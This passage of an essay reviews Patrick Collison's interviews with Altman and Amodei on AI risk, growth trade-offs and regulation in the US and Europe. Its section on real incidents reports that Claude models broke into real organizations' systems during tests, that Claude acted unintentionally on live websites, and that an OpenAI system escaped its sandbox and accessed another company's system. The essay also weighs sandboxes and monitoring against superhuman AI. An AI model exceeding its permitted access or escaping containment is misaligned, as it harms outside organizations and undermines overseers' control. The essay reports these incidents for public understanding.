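Altman's scenario of a trillion AIs requires someone to keep them only slightly smarter than people. On a podcast released on 6 December, he said governments would need to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, Newsweek). He wants people to remain able to understand AI and predict what will happen. He was especially worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself without human help. His confidence that nothing would go wrong for people was "not super-high".

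In the August interview, Altman said he feared both that people will lose control of AI and that attempts to prevent this will concentrate power in a few hands. The second fear is a good objection to letting a government decide how intelligent AI may become, since that would give it a great deal of power. Altman seems to have accepted this drawback, describing the conclusion as hard for a "natural-born tech accelerationist". Amodei also wants rules, and would give up a little economic growth for them, but he told Collison that a pause was impossible.

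A company's board could also impose a limit. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to bring him back under a new board chaired by Bret Taylor, later a guest of Collison's. If directors cannot remove a chief executive whom the staff and investors support, they may also struggle to make him stop training a model.

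### Strange mistakes and real incidents

In August 2025 Amodei told Collison that people judge AI too harshly for mistakes unlike their own. Collison suggested the example of driverless cars, which people hold to much higher standards than human drivers. Amodei agreed, and predicted that AI would make far fewer mistakes than people but stranger ones. A caller knows not to trust a customer service agent who slurs his words, but a model sounds just as fluent when it is wrong. Collison joked that someone needed to invent slurring for AI. Amodei said customers would have to get used to the difference.

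The double standard can be reasonable, though. Amodei's example was a person who makes a mistake 5 percent of the time and a model that makes one 1 percent of the time. If colleagues notice four out of five of the person's mistakes because the signs are familiar, but none of the model's, then mistakes get through 1 percent of the time in both cases. The model may also repeat the same mistake for every customer who uses it.

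Some strange mistakes by AI models affected organizations outside the labs in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation. They discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, and Anthropic judged this behavior misaligned. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

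OpenAI had a similar accident in July. During an evaluation, one of its systems escaped its sandbox, accessed another company's system and returned an answer. Altman called this OpenAI's biggest wake-up call, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). These systems were nowhere near a million times smarter than a security expert. Altman's thought experiment may show why sandboxes will eventually fail, but the labs had not yet built one as secure as Collison had in mind.

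The incidents also count against relying on a model's values alone, because a model with good values can still do harm if it misjudges what environment it is in. Anthropic's finding that its models hid nothing is reassuring about deception, but it does little to help the organizations whose systems the models entered.

The labs did make some sacrifices in response. OpenAI paused training for two weeks and announced new security measures. In October Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Altman told Fortune that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible case that people can control and monitor it, and that companies should be more open about serious accidents. But both companies acted after their models had reached the outside world, and each decided for itself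 when it was safe to carry on.

### The questions Collison left out

Collison's exchange with Altman on sandboxing is his best questioning on risk. He asked for a reason, offered a solution, and offered another when Altman found a flaw in the first. But in 虎嗅网's edited version, the exchange stays hypothetical, and neither man mentions the July escape. Raising it would have let Collison ask what OpenAI had got wrong and how it knew the fix would work.

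Collison pressed Amodei much less. Amodei said he had founded Anthropic partly because he doubted other labs' motives, then went on to talk about products, and Collison followed with a question about user interfaces. Later Amodei warned that some dangers of AI could "threaten humanity or civilization", and Collison next asked about the lack of an AI law. In Cheeky Pint's transcript, he never asks how likely Amodei thinks such a disaster is, or what evidence would make Anthropic stop training a model. Listeners could have checked Amodei's answers against the incidents that came a year later.

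Most coverage of the Musk and Altman episodes was about other subjects, so it added little on how seriously the labs take safety. Parekh discussed Altman's safety argument at length, but had already been making the same case for two years.

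## What regulation should look like in the United States and Europe

Near the end of their August 2025 interview, Collison asked Amodei whether "the big AI risk" was that governments would slightly misregulate the technology or slow it down. If AI could bring the 10 percent annual growth that Amodei had talked about, Collison suggested, people would then miss out on a great deal of welfare. At that rate an economy doubles in a little over seven years, so even a small reduction in growth adds up quickly.

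Amodei agreed about the stakes. In Cheeky Pint's transcript, he says that members of his family died of diseases that researchers cured a few years later. But he thought some of AI's dangers could threaten civilization, and he didn't want to take careless risks with them. He also thought a pause was impossible, because America's adversaries would keep developing AI and even mild restraint was up against "many trillions of dollars of capital". So he proposed accepting economic growth of 9 percent instead of 10 and using the difference to "buy insurance against all of these risks".

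Foreign competition is the stronger of his two reasons for ruling out a pause, because foreign rivals would be a problem even if every American wanted to stop. The other reason, opposition from investors, shows only that a pause would be hard to pass into law.

Collison had weakened his own case about seven minutes earlier by saying that existing AI could supply about ten years of good products even if progress stopped that day. If so, the public would lose fairly little from a short delay to the next model.

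### What one point of growth costs

Neither Collison nor Amodei worked out whether the trade is a good one. After ten years, output is 2.594 times its starting level with 10 percent growth and 2.367 times with 9 percent growth, or about 9 percent less. Amodei gave Collison no figure for the risk, so suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster that destroys everything, and count only the expected output in year ten.

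Without insurance, expected output is 0.9 × 2.594, or 2.334 times the starting level. To match that with 9 percent growth, the chance of avoiding disaster has to be 2.334 ÷ 2.367, or 98.6 percent. The insurance must therefore cut the risk from 10 percent to 1.4 percent, which would be hard for any safety law to do.

A temporary slowdown costs far less. If growth drops to 9 percent for one year and then recovers, the insurance only has to remove about 0.8 points.

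| Years of 9 percent growth | Output lost by the end | Points of risk the insurance must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 percent | 0.8 |
| 5 | 4.5 percent | 4.2 |
| 10 | 8.7 percent | 8.6 |
| 20 | 16.7 percent | 18.0, which is more than the whole risk |

If the slowdown lasted more than about eleven and a half years, even insurance that removed the entire risk would not be worthwhile on this measure. The result depends heavily on the length of the slowdown, and Amodei didn't say how long he expected it to last.

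The measure also undervalues insurance. It treats a 10 percent chance of losing everything as no worse than a certain loss of 10 percent, and hardly anyone feels that way about their own life. It excludes all the years after the tenth, which a disaster would wipe out too.

### Counting further ahead

A response on LessWrong, an online forum where many readers worry about AI risk, was mostly about those later years. *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* answers Collison with a 2014 essay by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked with Amodei at OpenAI. Christiano argued that material progress must end long before human history does. Even very slow growth, lasting for a small part of the sun's remaining life, would require every atom in the galaxy to be worth far more than all of modern society. In his view, faster progress now improves life for people today, but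 their distant descendants will reach the same limit either way.

If the ceiling is 1,000 times today's output, an economy growing by 10 percent a year reaches it in about 72 years, and one growing by 9 percent in about 80. After that, their output is identical. Over a thousand years, arriving eight years late loses very little output, while a disaster along the way destroys nearly all of it. The case for insurance therefore gets weaker over a few decades, then much stronger over centuries.

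The commenter then questioned the premise, seeing little evidence that people care as much about thousands of years from now as about the next 10 to 30. This is a reasonable doubt about Christiano's argument, but it does little to support Collison's, because a catastrophe within 30 years would kill people almost everyone already cares about.

The post also accuses Amodei of contradicting his own company. In "Core Views on AI Safety", published in 2023, Anthropic considered the possibility that making advanced AI safe is close to impossible, in which case the world might have to halt AI progress. It said people should act as though they might be in that situation "unless we have sufficient evidence that we are not". Two years later, Amodei told Collison that he was not at all an advocate of a pause.

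The two positions are partly compatible, since the 2023 document did not call for an immediate halt. Amodei also writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But the burden of proof has shifted, because Anthropic wanted evidence of safety in 2023 before it ruled out the worst case, and under Amodei's later promise it would stop only after seeing evidence of danger.

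### From transparency to a speed limit

Collison reminded Amodei of his earlier remark that he would be "really worried" if December 2025 arrived with no AI law. Amodei pointed to SB 53, a California bill on transparency about safety and security practices. He'd had mixed feelings about SB 1047, which California's governor had vetoed the year before. He thought its first version was too prescriptive, and that if the required tests looked stupid, companies would "comply in letter and not in spirit".

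SB 53 became law, and New York and Illinois passed their own transparency laws. By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks had grown too serious for transparency rules alone. He wanted rules modeled on those of agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he proposed mandatory tests for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Ten months earlier, he had warned Collison about badly chosen tests. An agency that can update its tests avoids some of that problem, because legislators don't have to pass a new law whenever a test goes out of date.

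In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for the labs to slow down. He cited AI's growing role in building its successors and the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems. He argued that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

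Postponing a boom would cost far more than losing one point of growth for a year. If pacing delayed 10 percent annual growth by one year, and the economy grew by an ordinary 2 percent in the meantime, output would be about 7 percent lower from then on. To justify that loss, pacing would have to remove about 7 points of the hypothetical 10 percent risk. The true cost is probably smaller, because there is still so much to do with existing models.

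On 30 November Amodei outlined a law. According to Parekh, it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the main requirements:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release or even internal training.
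- Outside evaluators would work inside the labs with roughly the same access as employees.
- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Parekh describes thresholds that a model could not pass without matching gains in safety and security.

The waiting period would give people time to examine a model before it helps shape its successor. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has so far adopted only 14 for itself. It has also postponed training its next model from November to January. The shorter period makes sense because a company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, while a law would hold them all back equally. Voluntary restraint can therefore achieve little in a close race.

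Amodei still rejects a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He had told Collison only that a pause was impossible. He now adds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology's benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. To keep China from catching up, he would restrict its access to chips and data centers and tighten security at the American labs.

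Amodei wants Anthropic to lead the field so that its safety practices spread to other companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts this strategy, arguing that Anthropic's lead also encourages those companies to race towards superintelligence and that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate".

In the interview, Collison suggested modern bank regulation as a good example of how to manage a risky activity. Amodei now cites bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff, as a precedent for the plan to put evaluators inside the labs. Collison said bank regulation works well "once we figured out the regulatory environment", but governments figured it out through a long series of crises that their countries survived, and there may not be time to do that with AI.

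### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that its rules would favor giants because start-ups couldn't afford to comply. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him as saying that such fixed costs suit a big lab with one family of models, but not the many small custom models that businesses use. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he had made a similar attack in August. The DMV is the American office that licenses drivers and is notorious for its queues. Sacks predicted long waits for approval and an advantage for China.

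Sacks's point about small custom models doesn't fit a law that covers only frontier companies. Amodei had said in August that he tries to design rules that slow the biggest labs and help smaller competitors. Sacks has a better case about a start-up trying to catch up with Anthropic, because it would face the full cost of the rules just as it became a serious rival. Exempting everyone else also has a drawback, since safety advocates worry about small models that anyone can download and modify.

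Kahn points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison is limited because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. In 2025 Amodei told Collison that only three to six companies could build and pay for such models. Regulation could make that concentration harder to undo, though it didn't cause it.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval system. Liability has an advantage for ordinary harms, because companies don't have to wait for permission and careless ones pay afterwards. It is a poor safeguard against a catastrophe, since the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and says that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from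 being sued.

Congress had passed none of this by early December. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation. In the meantime, Amodei wants states to stay free to pass stricter rules than any federal law.

### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), labs would agree on the limits and show that their safeguards work before going past each one.

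Altman and Brockman warn that humans may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it is far beyond their understanding. A month earlier, Altman had told Collison that confidence in a model's alignment is the safeguard that matters once sandboxes and monitoring fail, but the new warning implies that this safeguard may not be enough either.

Any such limit needs a way to measure how capable a model is. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and if it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5.

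Perplexity is a simple measure, but it mainly reflects what a model learns by imitating text. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting the next word. A lab could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still build a dangerous model.

Amodei's waiting period would control how fast models improve but set no final limit, while OpenAI's proposal would stop them at a given level until the labs had shown adequate safeguards. OpenAI's proposal is more ambitious, but if it depends on the labs agreeing, one company could defeat it by refusing. Amodei makes the same argument against self-regulation.

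### If you ran the agency

Collison is interested in how regulators work, and he often asks guests to imagine being in charge. Stripe's chapter lists for 2025 include "If Vlad ran the SEC", with Vlad Tenev of the trading app Robinhood on America's financial markets regulator; "If Keller ran the FAA", with Keller Cliffton of the drone delivery company Zipline; "If Mackenzie ran the USDA", with Mackenzie Burnett of the farm software company Ambrook on the Department of Agriculture; and "If Julia was energy tsar", with Julia DeWahl, whose company Antares is developing small nuclear reactors.

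The question draws on what people know from dealing with an agency. The answers also tend to favor fewer rules, because founders see every delay to their own product but may never see an accident that a rule prevented. DeWahl's episode covers the opposite mistake. According to its description, the old mandate of America's nuclear regulator made zero "the safest number of reactors". A regulator held responsible only for accidents has little reason to approve anything, and an FAA for AI could have the same problem unless its mandate also required it to consider the harm from delay.

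None of the AI interviews has a chapter of this kind. Amodei would have been a good person to ask, since he later proposed a regulator like the FAA for the AI industry.

Stripe's annual letter for 2025 ends with a part called "A Republic of Permissions", which takes up about the last three minutes of the 27-minute audio version. The title suggests a complaint about how much in America now requires official approval, which would fit Collison's worry about misregulation.

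### Europe

Collison's writing on European government has focused more on construction than on AI. In an October 2025 essay for the *Irish Times*, he argued that Ireland had become too slow at building homes and infrastructure, partly because politicians had given too much power to unelected agencies. That may be why he sees slow approval as a danger in its own right, though delaying a railway carries very different risks from delaying an AI model.

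In July 2025, Collison discussed the "EU acceleration movement" with Pieter Levels, a prominent supporter. The movement wants Europe to make it easier to start and grow companies. They spent less than three minutes on it, then another minute on entrepreneurship in the EU. Levels runs his businesses alone, so paperwork that a large company would barely notice can take up much of his week. This is a good argument for exempting small firms from AI rules, but it is little help in deciding how to regulate a lab that spends billions on a model.

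Nadella's episode has more than six minutes on data sovereignty, the idea that a country's data should stay under its own laws. By 2026 European governments also had to worry about access to the models themselves, because keeping data at home is little help if another government can switch off the model that uses it. Kahn reports that in June the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, which helped prompt the British government to study how losing American models would affect the country. Britain has a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a £500 million fund for domestic AI.

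Judging by the chapter titles, Collison and his fellow interviewers never asked a lab leader about the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. When he and Amodei discussed regulation, they covered only American law, although the Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, four days before the episode came out. Those rules require developers of the most powerful models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, much as Amodei's plan would in the United States.

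The Act also addresses how to define which models the rules cover, a problem the American proposals have yet to solve. It presumes that a model is in its highest-risk group if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, while Amodei's waiting period depends on what counts as "significantly greater capabilities". *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the Act with several state bills and finds that governments still disagree about key definitions and about whom the rules should cover.

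Collison could also have looked to Europe for evidence on his question about misregulation. By the time he interviewed Pichai and Altman in 2026, their companies had been dealing with the Act for months, and he could have asked what it had delayed.
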